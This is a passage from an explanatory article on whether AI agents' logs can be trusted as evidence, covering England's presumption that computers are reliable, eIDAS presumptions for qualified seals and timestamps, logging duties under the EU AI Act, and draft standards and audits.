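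An agent's log could put someone in the same position. Suppose prosecutors charged the firm's finance manager with fraud because the harness had logged a click on "Confirm" under her account. The court would start by presuming that the harness was working. To challenge that, she would need the harness's code, its fault reports and the authorization server's log, all of which her employer holds. The record could mislead the court even if nobody had tampered with it, since SWE-agent lost tool calls from its records without any tampering.

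### Where reform in England stands

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025 and took responses until 15 April. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out material that a device merely captures, such as emails, photographs and breathalyser readings.

Agent logs contain both kinds of material, and some entries are hard to classify. The email that arrived at the press address is captured, while the model's statement that it sent the email is generated. The harness's entry for the tool call is harder to classify because the harness copies the recipient from the model's reply, but software also determines what is recorded. A reform that excluded such entries as mere recordings would miss the faults that Dai and colleagues found.

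In the House of Lords, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed to abolish the presumption. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces her amendment, under which a court could admit computer evidence in any of three situations:

- nobody challenged it
- the court thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it
- the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable

She withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, had left a meeting with the minister expecting a change to the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He complained that this would keep the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. The bill became the *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (UK Parliament, 2026) in May, so abolishing the presumption by statute would now take another bill.

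New court rules could still help if they give defendants access to the system behind the evidence. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer's error without that access. Arbuthnot said criminal courts have kept working in France, Germany and India, which have stricter requirements according to the minister's own letter. He was answering the usual objection to reform, which is that so many prosecutions involve computer records that proving each one would overwhelm the courts.

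### The narrower presumptions in EU law

The EU's eIDAS regulation also creates presumptions about electronic records, but they are narrower and don't cover whether a computer was right. An electronic seal is the equivalent of a company's signature. It is "qualified" if it meets the regulation's technical requirements and rests on a certificate from a supervised trust service provider. Courts presume that data with a qualified seal are intact and that their stated origin is correct. They also presume that the date and time on a qualified timestamp are accurate and that the data attached to it are intact.

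A 2024 amendment added qualified electronic ledgers. Courts presume that the records in such a ledger are intact and in the correct chronological order.

If the law firm put a qualified seal on its agent's log and a qualified timestamp on the latest hash, an opponent who disputed the log's origin, integrity or time of stamping would have to disprove it. These presumptions don't cover whether an entry is true, so the opponent would not have to disprove that the agent sent the emails. They also don't cover completeness, since a firm can seal a log with one email missing. The presumptions are sensibly limited to what the cryptography and the supervised provider can support, and the parties have to prove the rest.

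Ordinary seals and timestamps carry no such presumption, although a court can't refuse to admit them merely because they are electronic or not qualified. Anyone relying on a vendor's "eIDAS timestamps" should therefore ask whether they are qualified.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that summarises documents and emails them for a law firm would probably not be high-risk, so the Act would not require logging.

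The Act divides its duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. The provider is not necessarily the company that serves the model, and a firm that builds an agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
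|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, when designing the system | The system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime, including events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its operation |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |

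Article 12 lists what logs must record, at least, for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a face. The list includes the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Other high-risk systems have no comparable list, so the developer of a recruitment agent, for example, has to work out which events are relevant.

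These articles require logs to be kept, but they don't require an independent party to write them. The harness can write the log and the operator can store it. The articles also don't require signatures, an outside checkpoint or a comparison with another party's record. The duty covers only logs "under its control". If the model provider is neither the system's provider nor its deployer, it may hold useful copies of the model's replies that those two don't have to keep.

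*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by the developer of a tool for signed receipts, argues that the Act requires records that a stranger can verify without trusting the operator. The Act's text doesn't say this, though it would be a better rule. The post's numbered receipts also wouldn't reveal an action that nobody logged. Its example of a dispute eighteen months after the event does show a practical problem, since an operator that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum might have none left to verify.

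Under the AI Act, regulators can ask a provider for the logs it controls. But for most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance before the system goes on the market, with no outside assessor. An operator that cites the Act as proof that its logs are accurate is therefore usually citing a requirement to keep logs, and an independent party may never have checked whether that requirement was met.

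### Standards and audits still taking shape

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. ISO/IEC 24970, which covers logging by AI systems, was a draft international standard in 2025. European standards bodies are preparing prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight; the prefix "pr" marks it as a draft. Once the EU cites a finished European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Following a draft doesn't create that presumption, so a buyer should ask which version a vendor followed and whether the EU has cited it.

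Unlike the AI Act, the IETF draft on managing agents' identities requires audit records to be tamper-evident. But its minimum fields leave out an action's arguments, which Zhao notes the security organisation OWASP advises operators to log. The draft also leaves the policy and the compliance criteria to each deployment.

Lawmakers can instead call for independent audits, as Illinois's SB 315 sets out to do. What a customer can learn from such an audit depends on the criteria, the level of assurance and the auditor's access to records from outside the company. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own written framework, the company can pass with a weak one. The customer should also ask whether the audit covers the agent in question, because an audit of a developer's safety procedures won't show who approved a law firm's emails.
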